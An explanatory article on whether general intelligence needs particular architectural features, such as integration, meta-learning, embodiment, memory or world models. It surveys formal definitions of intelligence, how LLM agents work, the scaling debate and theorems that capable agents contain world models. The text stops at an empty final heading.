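# Architectural requirements for general intelligence: integration, meta-learning and embodiment

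## General and narrow intelligence

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, including tasks that a system's designers did not foresee. Developers build or train a narrow system for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a general machine needs a new architecture (the fixed structure that determines a system's parts, how they connect and how they learn) or only a larger version of an existing design. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "general".

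The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s wanted to build general machines. According to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), mainstream research turned to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Calls for general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007, and the people who answered them adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) to distinguish their work.

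Two IBM machines are the standard examples of narrow intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Watson beat two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that neither could readily apply its skill to other problems. Deep Blue needed substantial reprogramming for any other kind of problem. Adapting Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre support meant rewriting significant parts of it and having people score new data, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new sort of task. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until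 people reworked it.

Chess once looked like a better test of general intelligence than it proved to be. In 1973, Allen Newell listed the abilities that human players use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them too. Deep Blue won largely by search. According to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, its builders learned how to make a chess machine but very little about human thought. Humans are the only known case of general intelligence, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) warns against assuming that any general intelligence must have the features humans happen to have.

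A system can also be general without being able to do everything. Wang and Ben Goertzel describe a general system as one with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Human generality has limits too. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of thumb. For this reason, some classifications treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an older scheme that has two levels of breadth, narrow and general, with a newer one that has five.

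### Three definitions of generality

Legg and Hutter, two theorists of machine learning, condensed dozens of informal definitions into one statement: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and receives observations in return. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses that action from what it has observed. Its "universal intelligence" is

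Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. In words: take every environment that a computer could simulate, find how well the agent does in each, and add up the results, counting simple environments for more than complicated ones. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

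Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weight over an infinite list. Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

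Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and the machine would earn almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a toy program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. They are much less sure where a human would rank.

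The measure has limitations, which they acknowledge. No computer can calculate K. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, the fact that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. The ranking of two agents can change with the programming language used for the descriptions. The formula also doesn't supply a concrete set of tasks to run. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) tries to fill this gap with small artificial worlds whose difficulty an experimenter can set.

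Chollet, then at Google, objects to measuring performance without considering how it was achieved. He argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top human players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

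So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, and leaving out some weighting and averaging, his measure is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a good solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest program that performs perfectly in training provides. If the training solution already works on a task, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the score. The full measure averages over a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet takes the range of human experience as his reference. He too measures information by the length of the shortest programs, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed, and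 he mentions using approximations to it.

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as a classifier sorting unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across one domain, and a household robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet uses "general intelligence" to mean this degree.

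Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sees a contradiction in Chollet's admission that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. This objection is largely about the word "general", since Chollet says explicitly that generality depends on a chosen range of tasks.

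*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach. It counts an AI as AGI if the AI's mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. The paper scores an AI on ten abilities, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

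The list is narrower than its source. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones. They do this to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, so poor physical coordination cannot lower a system's score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weighting, asking whether a system that cannot retain any new information deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Such a system could still reach 90%.

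### What happens with memorised answers

Suppose a developer obtains every question in such a battery and writes a program that looks up each answer in a table. The program scores 100% on the battery. It scores close to zero on Chollet's measure, because all the answers were priors and nothing remained to generalise. Like Deep Blue, it also scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the questions make up a tiny part of the space of environments.

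In the 1960s, a programmer named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet comments that in such cases the developer solves the test and the program merely records the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues provide some protection against developers doing this, because they specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can bring new ones.

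An enormously larger version of the table could hold the action that an excellent learner would take after every history likely to matter in the simpler environments. Nobody could build it, but in principle Legg and Hutter's formula would give it nearly the same value as the learner, because the formula depends only on what an agent does, not on how it does it. Chollet's measure would still be close to zero, so the two formal definitions, which agree about Deep Blue, disagree about this table.

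The choice of definition therefore affects both what can count as a requirement and whether real systems qualify as general. Chollet's definition requires a general system to learn, whereas under Legg and Hutter's, learning is a means to high reward, and possibly not the only one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The individual verdicts deserve caution because one person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the definitions measure different quantities even if some of those verdicts are wrong.

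### How a current frontier system works

The most capable general-purpose systems of 2026 have a large language model at their centre. Such a model is a neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. What it computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. DeepSeek-V2, already an old model by the field's standards, has 236 billion weights, according to *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025).

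Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a vast amount of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. The network can learn any regularities that help with prediction, including those of grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming them in. Many models also train on images, which software cuts into patches and converts into lists of numbers that the network can process alongside text.

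A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering a question. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automated check, such as whether code passes its tests.

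A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so any task-specific information they lack must be supplied through the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. DeepSeek-V2's window holds 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, and some newer models accept far more.

By itself the model only produces output such as text, so developers surround it with ordinary software that lets it act. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a web search or some code to run, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. The functions it can request this way are its tools, and repeating the cycle turns the model into an agent. For example, when an agent repairs a faulty program, the model requests the file and the software inserts it. The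 model then writes a correction and requests a test run. If the test fails, the error message becomes part of the input for the next attempt. ReAct, a method that Qureshi and colleagues describe, alternates written reasoning with actions in this way.

The procedure surrounding a model can affect its performance a good deal. Qureshi and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4's success rate on one combinatorial puzzle rose from 4% with a single line of written reasoning to 74% with a method that explored several lines and backed out of bad ones. This is only one puzzle, but the weights were the same in both cases, so a description of the network alone omits part of the architecture that produced the result.

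### The proposed requirements

Researchers who doubt that larger models of this kind will be enough usually point to integration, meta-learning or embodiment. Integration means joining abilities so that the rest of a system can use one part's information or results. Qureshi and colleagues argue that intelligence arises from joining memory and reasoning in this way rather than from scale alone. Meta-learning means learning, over many tasks, something that makes a new task faster or easier to learn. Its advocates consider it necessary because designers cannot prepare a system for tasks they did not foresee. Embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which a system acts, senses the result and adjusts its next action. Those who think it necessary hold that a system without a body cannot properly connect its words to the things they refer to. Others hold that the gap between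 narrow and general systems is one of quantity, and that general learning methods will close it with enough data, computing power and weights. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, attributes this view to nearly the whole industry and disputes it.

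## What it means to call something a requirement

Someone who says that general intelligence requires a body, memory, or the ability to learn could mean any of four things. These four claims differ in strength, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

The strongest claim is that the property follows from the definition of intelligence. Chollet's definition requires learning in this sense, because a system that acquires no skills has no efficiency at acquiring them to measure. A critic can refute such a claim by describing a system that fits the definition but lacks the property, even if nobody could build it. The enormous lookup table is a counterexample to the claim that Legg and Hutter's definition requires learning, since it scores well without learning.

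A resource requirement is a property that any system with finite data and computing power would need. The table is not a counterexample, because no machine could hold it. In *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025) make this type of argument about attention, the selection of what is worth processing. They are planning robots that learn tasks by talking with a human teacher. They concede that a powerful enough system could record everything that reaches its sensors, but say that learning from the recording would be unfeasible because so little of it is informative.

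A single working system without the property would refute a resource requirement. Deep Blue, for example, refuted some researchers' expectation that a champion chess machine would need human players' abilities. Confirming a resource requirement is much harder. Fifty years of failed attempts to build a system without the property may mean only that nobody has had the right idea. Firm confirmation therefore requires a mathematical proof, which applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions.

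Practical requirements are weaker. To call a property a practical requirement is to claim that every approach to general intelligence engineers currently know involves it. A hypothetical design without the property counts against this claim only if someone can build it. A new method that worked without the property would make the claim out of date, but would not show that it was wrong when it was made. Often people mean only that the cheapest or most promising approaches involve the property. A single exception is then weak evidence against the claim, and testing it would require comparing costs and results across many projects.

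Finally, the property may be necessary only for intelligence that resembles ours. Evidence against this claim would have to come from a person who lacks the property but otherwise thinks as other people do, or from a machine that lacks it but matches humans in whatever respects the claim specifies. A general machine that worked very differently from us wouldn't count. Emotion may be one such property. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) includes it among the capabilities of human-like agents, but allows that an artificial agent might only have to fake it when dealing with people.

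People can easily argue for one of these claims and conclude another. The fact that humans use an ability in some task supports the claim about human-like intelligence, but people then tend to treat it as a limit on machines in general, as the chess researchers did.

### Required functions and required parts

The word "requirement" is also ambiguous because it can mean something the system must do, such as remember, or a component it must have, such as a memory module.

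A hypothetical robot runs on a rail down the middle of a long, plain corridor. At the entrance it sees a red or a green light. At the far end it must turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. A neural network controls the robot, and its output depends only on the current camera image. At the far end that image is the same in both cases, so if the colours are equally common, the robot will turn the correct way half the time. Adding weights or training the network for longer can't change this. To turn the correct way every time, the robot has to carry one bit of information down the corridor, recording which colour it saw.

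The robot doesn't need a memory module to retain the light's color until it has to turn. A designer could show the network its last thousand images at once, feed part of its output back in as input so that a signal persists, or let it write to a file. If the designer takes the robot off the rail and puts it on wheels, even the original network can succeed. The robot can drive along the left wall after a red light and the right wall after a green one, so that its position at the end determines which way to turn. Every version needs some way to preserve the information about the light, but no particular part is required for that.

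*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, which reviews a long-running design for a complete agent, calls requirements on structure less fundamental because they constrain how someone builds the architecture rather than what it does. It gives language as an example. Soar has no part dedicated to language, but some agents built in it can handle a restricted form of English using knowledge stored in general-purpose memories.

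Arguments that general intelligence requires a particular component are often weakest in the step from what an agent must do to what parts it must have. Pollock, in *OSCAR*, starts from the idea that a generally intelligent agent must be able to function while ignorant of most facts. It follows fairly directly that the agent must draw conclusions from incomplete information and withdraw them when it learns something that undermines them. Pollock's architecture does this with a defeasible reasoner, a component built on formal logic that makes and retracts inferences. But a system could also change its conclusions by revising probabilities, and it would not need such a component.

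Experiments can at least test claims about parts. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) uses simulations to test four cognitive architectures on four kinds of task. All the tasks require dynamic binding, which is temporarily attaching a thing to a role, such as treating a cup as the object to grasp. They differ in whether they also require relations between several things (such as "larger than"), matching relations in one situation to those in another, or both. The experimenters designed the tasks so that no system could solve them from superficial features of the input, and each task required generalising from a single earlier example.

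When an architecture fails under these conditions, the experimenters can trace the failure to the structure it lacks rather than to a shortage of training data. But they can only test the architectures they have, and a fifth design might succeed without that structure. Experiments like this therefore support claims about practical requirements better than claims about resource requirements.

### Deriving requirements from the world and the task

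Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, tried to derive requirements for an agent's architecture from eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. They treated these characteristics as influences on how an agent should behave, and inferred twelve requirements from them. Adams and colleagues reprinted both lists in 2012 with small changes.

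In their version, the environment is complex, dynamic and open, with diverse and richly structured objects. Regularities that matter to the agent's tasks occur on several time scales, and other agents affect how well it does. Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel. The agent's interactions with its surroundings are complex but limited. It has limited computing resources and exists continually over a long period.

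The first of the twelve requirements is that new tasks should not require reprogramming. The agent must also realise a symbol system, which means roughly that it can combine symbols into structures and reason with them. Seven requirements concern what it must be able to represent and use:

- knowledge tied to one sense, such as images
- large bodies of diverse knowledge
- knowledge that ranges from the specific to the general
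- knowledge that may be complete for one task and patchy for another
- beliefs about things that it cannot currently perceive
- rich, hierarchical knowledge for controlling its actions
- knowledge about its own thinking

It must be able to deliberate briefly or at length. The last two requirements are that it learn in diverse and comprehensive ways, and that it learn incrementally and online, meaning while it operates.

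Most of these are functions. The symbol system could be a function or a part, depending on whether the agent only has to handle symbolic problems or has to store symbolic structures internally.

A robot that runs errands in an apartment block for ten years illustrates such an inference. The premises are that its environment is open and that it exists for a long time, and the conclusion is that it needs to learn incrementally and online.

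Adams and colleagues, who added openness to the list, take it to mean that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. New tenants will move in and someone will install a lift with an unfamiliar panel, so the robot's designers can't supply everything it needs to know. Scheibl and colleagues likewise say that it is not feasible to deploy robots for everyday activities with all the required knowledge. The robot has to get some of that knowledge from experience, or from people, after it starts work.

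Because the robot will exist for a long time, it has to remember how to use the new lift. It will use the lift thousands of times over ten years, whereas a robot that worked for one afternoon could work out how to use it and then forget. The robot's existence is also continual, so it has to learn while it works. It may need the lift again in five minutes, and there is no long shutdown in which engineers could retrain it.

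The learning doesn't yet have to be incremental. In principle the robot could store its whole history and relearn everything from the beginning each time something new happened. After n experiences it would have processed

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

items. For 1,000 experiences that is 500,500 items, compared with 1,000 for a robot that processes each experience once and adds the result to what it already knows. For a million experiences it is about 500 billion. To rule this out, the argument needs another characteristic from the list, the agent's limited computing resources. The inference therefore takes three premises, and what it yields is a resource requirement, which an agent with unlimited computing power could escape.

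The first step is the easiest to dispute, because openness is a matter of degree. Developers who train a model on a vast amount of text can supply far more in advance than designers could in 2010, possibly including the manual for the lift, but they can't supply the names of next year's tenants. Developers might also replace the robot's software every month with a version trained on the previous month's records. The company would then be doing part of the learning, so whether the system itself must learn depends on where one draws its boundary. The conclusion also requires only the function of learning, which the robot could perform by changing its weights or by keeping notes that it consults later.

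Adams and colleagues' change to the first requirement bears on that boundary. Laird and Wray called for a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues instead required that new tasks not need reprogramming, so that a system could grow and perhaps change its structure dramatically, provided it made the changes itself. This moved the restriction from the system's design to the help it may receive. A robot that needs engineers to prepare it for each new task would fail the revised requirement, even if its structure never changed.

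Laird and Wray hypothesised that each requirement on their list is necessary for human-level intelligence, and assumed that the list is not yet sufficient. They proposed building agents to test both claims, and warned that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be possible to extend to the rest. Adams and colleagues expected other research approaches to produce somewhat different lists.

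Soar's record suggests the caution about sufficiency was justified. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* rates the design on 15 capabilities from a similar list, marking eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no", and still concludes that something essential is missing. One explanation it offers is that a capability demonstrated on several tasks may still be too narrow for a general agent, which a checklist can miss.

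Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, complain that most earlier lists rest on their creators' intuitions. They start from a real job, the part of air traffic control that manages the flow of arriving aircraft and keeps them a minimum distance apart. They reason that humans do this job and a general system should be able to learn anything a human can, so general intelligence requires whatever the job requires. They arrive at four groups of requirements: learning from many kinds of source, building new knowledge on old, coping with change, and letting people understand how the system reaches its decisions.

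This list also includes online learning, but for a different reason. Directives in air traffic control can change from day to day, and if the minimum separation changes, a controller should be able to tell the system and have it adapt almost at once. The agreement between two derivations with different starting points is mildly reassuring, although Bieger and Thórisson knew the earlier list.

Other items on Bieger and Thórisson's list are less convincing as requirements for intelligence. For example, they want the user to be able to switch off each learned task separately, so that an airport can introduce automation gradually. An airport might reasonably refuse to use a machine without these switches, but lacking them wouldn't make the machine less intelligent. Bieger and Thórisson describe their requirements as a minimal set and don't claim that it is sufficient or complete.

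### Lists drawn from human intelligence

Other lists of requirements are based on human intelligence. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that any human-like learner must start with certain capacities. These include intuitive physics (a basic grasp of how objects behave), intuitive psychology (a basic grasp of other minds) and the ability to build complex ideas from simpler ones. The claim covers only human-like learners, so a general machine that learned in some other way wouldn't refute it. The claim is also stronger than saying that a learner must eventually have these capacities.

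*What General Intelligence Requires*, by Subhomoy Bakshi of a New Delhi law firm, proposes 23 constraints on any general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi began with 30 candidates and merged those that overlapped. To stay on the list, a constraint had to be necessary for any general intelligence, not follow from another constraint, operate at its own level of description, and have support from at least two independent traditions. He examines six in depth and presents the other 17 as candidates for further study.

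Symbol grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they refer to, shows how the method works. An AI researcher asks whether a model's tokens connect to anything besides other tokens, and an anthropologist notes that people form concepts by handling the things their words denote. The legal reason is that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world can't serve as a witness or make a contract, and the economic reason is that markets can't coordinate through representations that don't refer to real states of affairs. These last two reasons are about taking part in human institutions, and a system could be unable to testify but still able to learn an enormous range of tasks.

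Humans are Bakshi's only example of general intelligence, so he relies on a necessity test to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. A property passes if a system without it would fail to meet his definition of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. The test seems too easy to pass. Sight might qualify, since a person blind from birth can't match paint colours by eye, but nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. The test also has to be applied by argument, because there is no second kind of general intelligence to check for the property. His list of requirements is best treated as a set of hypotheses, which is close to how he describes it.

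### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, calls the overall architecture the most important design choice in giving a complete agent human-like powers. The best-known opposing argument is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. In Bakshi's summary, computation has reliably driven progress in AI, rather than structure that researchers build in by hand.

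The argument is roughly that when researchers build their understanding of a problem into a program, the program improves immediately. After that, the hand-built part gets better only when people improve it, and it can rule out solutions they haven't thought of. General methods, chiefly search and learning, start off worse but improve with more computing power. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, these methods eventually overtake the hand-built ones.

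As an invented example, suppose a hand-built system makes errors on 20% of cases and does not improve. A general method starts at 40%, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a quarter of its errors. Its error rate falls to 30%, then 22.5%, then about 17%, so it overtakes the hand-built system after three increases. This relationship, in which errors fall by a constant proportion each time computation is multiplied by a constant factor, is a power law. Bakshi credits Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with supplying the empirical basis for Sutton's view by measuring relationships of this form.

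The scaling hypothesis goes further than the bitter lesson and predicts that larger models trained on more data, perhaps with refinements to the architecture, will approach general intelligence. Kriuk states a strong form of it: the structure of general intelligence is latent in the statistical regularities of large, diverse datasets, and a large enough model will extract it. A person could accept the bitter lesson and reject the scaling hypothesis, because general methods may beat hand-built ones even if the current general method is not enough to reach general intelligence.

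Kriuk's objection starts from the record of scaling. He accepts that large models have had triumphant success in covering many tasks, but sees only partial progress in adapting to new ones without human help, since people still choose the prompts, the data for further training and much else. He sees almost no progress in models changing their own structure to suit a problem. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, remains a transformer even when a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) would do better.

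The complaint about human help is serious, and it concerns a function. The complaint about structure is weaker. It concerns a part, and a model with access to tools can do without that part by writing a decision tree as a program and running it, just as people can do long division without being built like calculators.

Bakshi makes a different objection. He accepts the measured scaling relationships, but argues that better benchmark scores aren't evidence that a system meets the structural requirements, because the benchmarks don't test for all of them. That is fair, but it isn't evidence that larger models lack the required properties. It therefore helps that he makes five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against him.

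A defender of the bitter lesson can accept that general intelligence needs memory, planning and a grasp of physics. They claim that people don't have to design these things, because training will produce whatever helps the system succeed. This claim conflicts with practical requirements for hand-built parts, and with the idea that a learner must start with intuitive physics, since it might acquire that from data. It is compatible with definitional and resource requirements for functions such as memory and planning.

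Some design work is also still needed, as the robot on the rail illustrates. Once its designer feeds part of the network's output back in as input, training that rewards correct turns can lead the network to retain the colour of the light without anyone programming it to. If the network receives only the current image, no amount of computation will make it retain the colour.

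## What a competent general agent can be proved to contain

Some researchers have tried to prove that any agent that performs well on enough goals must have a certain internal structure, no matter how its developers built it. Most of this work concerns world models.

A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the effects of the agent's actions. A robot has a small piece of one if it encodes that pressing a lift's button opens the doors nine times in ten. People use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term has covered video generators and learned simulators, and even an ordinary policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Some researchers also use the term for a representation of the present state alone, such as the position on a game board, which by itself predicts nothing.

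In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an intelligent agent can do without internal representations if it keeps sensing and acting, because the world is its own best model. Developers have since trained many capable agents without giving them an explicit world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether such agents really lack one.

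### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at a proof is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. The theorem's slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

Richens and colleagues explain that Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted such a policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state.

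Suppose a guard has to stop a gate from swinging in the wind. Holding it shut works in any weather, so a perfect guard does the same thing in a calm, an east wind and a west wind. Under Conant and Ashby's interpretation, the guard's behaviour counts as a model of the system, but nobody could learn anything about the wind from it.

### How a first action reveals a probability

Richens and colleagues prove a result whose conditions such trivial policies can't meet. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities with a limit on the error.

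The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to go wrong and how hard engineers are to find.

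For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve, where δ is the shortfall. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

The proof relies on goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a lift's doors open with probability P each time a robot presses the button. The robot's goal is either to raise its left arm now and then have the doors open at most k times in ten presses, or to raise its right arm now and then have them open more than k times. The robot can't change P, so its best choice is to raise the arm paired with the more likely result.

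If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when k is 3 or more. The experimenter can vary k, see where the robot switches arms, and estimate P as 3/10 without ever seeing the robot press the button.

Ten presses give only a rough estimate, because a perfect robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. More presses narrow the range but make the goal deeper. A goal with N presses has depth 2N + 1: one sub-goal for the arm, and two for each press and its result. An imperfect robot may also switch too early or too late. Allowing for both problems, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

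√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 (25 presses) and 0.033 at a depth of 501 (250 presses). We can learn a good deal even from a poor agent if its goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at depth 501 the error is still at most 0.1.

The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 501 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to treat some rare events as impossible.

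The theorem does not apply to agents whose only goals must be achieved with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how good that action is. For a robot with one chance to open a door, pressing the green button rather than the red one is optimal if green works 90% of the time and red 20%, but also if both work 5% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limit on any of the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task needs several coordinated steps.

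Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ, so the procedure can work in cases the proof doesn't cover. But these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

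### Random policies, blind agents and simpler goals

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on each of these either-or goals, yet we could learn nothing about the lift from its choices.

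The extension to agents with incomplete information covers even a robot whose sensors always give the same reading. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state of the environment and have no deadline. After raising an arm, a blind robot can wander at random until it has happened to press the button enough times, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. The only choice that matters is which arm to raise, and the robot needs the odds to choose correctly.

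Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this way of stating goals. If goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind robot could be optimal while containing no information about the lift. A penalty for delay might also make the result false. The extension is less reassuring about real agents than its title suggests, since people usually want a robot to finish its errands on time and to know when it has finished.

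Cifuentes also requires the agent to be competent at a narrower range of goals. The original goals list every order in which the results could occur, and there are 5,200,300 orders in which the doors can open exactly 12 times in 25 presses. The new goals compare two sequences, a run of r openings and a run of s failures. An optimal agent's first action shows whether P^r is larger than (1 − P)^s, so an experimenter can narrow the estimate of P by varying r and s. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, 1/√n falls by a factor of 10 and (log n)/n by a factor of 50.

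### Good performance on average

An agent that meets a standard on every goal is hard to find, so Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average over a specified collection of tests. He treats each test as a bet on whether something will happen. He calls results of this kind selection theorems, borrowing an idea from John Wentworth.

If an outcome has an 80% chance, an agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet a tenth of the time wins 74% of the time, a relative shortfall of 7.5%. An agent with a smaller shortfall on such bets must choose wrongly less than a tenth of the time. Wrong bets on a near coin toss barely lower the win rate, so good performance is little evidence that the agent chooses correctly on those bets. Nayebi uses this relationship to derive a limit on the average error of the recovered world model, and the limit also holds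 for random policies.

When the agent can't see the full state, simple bets are not enough to recover the probabilities, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same choice. Nayebi shows that they can be recovered if the agent must also choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, the probability implied by its choices is between 60% and 70%.

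A perfect recovered model supports predictions about interventions, such as what will probably happen if the agent presses a button. But in general it doesn't support counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Nayebi's proof in effect compares two machines, each with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin toss. In machine A, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In machine B, it lights on heads for the left button and on tails for the right.

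Each button lights the lamp half the time in both machines, so the same policy works equally well in either. If the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights, the coin came up heads. Had it pressed the right button instead, the lamp would have lit in machine A but stayed dark in machine B. An agent can pass any test of how well it achieves these goals without representing that difference. People often reason about what would have happened had they acted differently, and anyone who considers this ability necessary for general intelligence needs an argument that doesn't rely on such tests.

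### What an agent must remember

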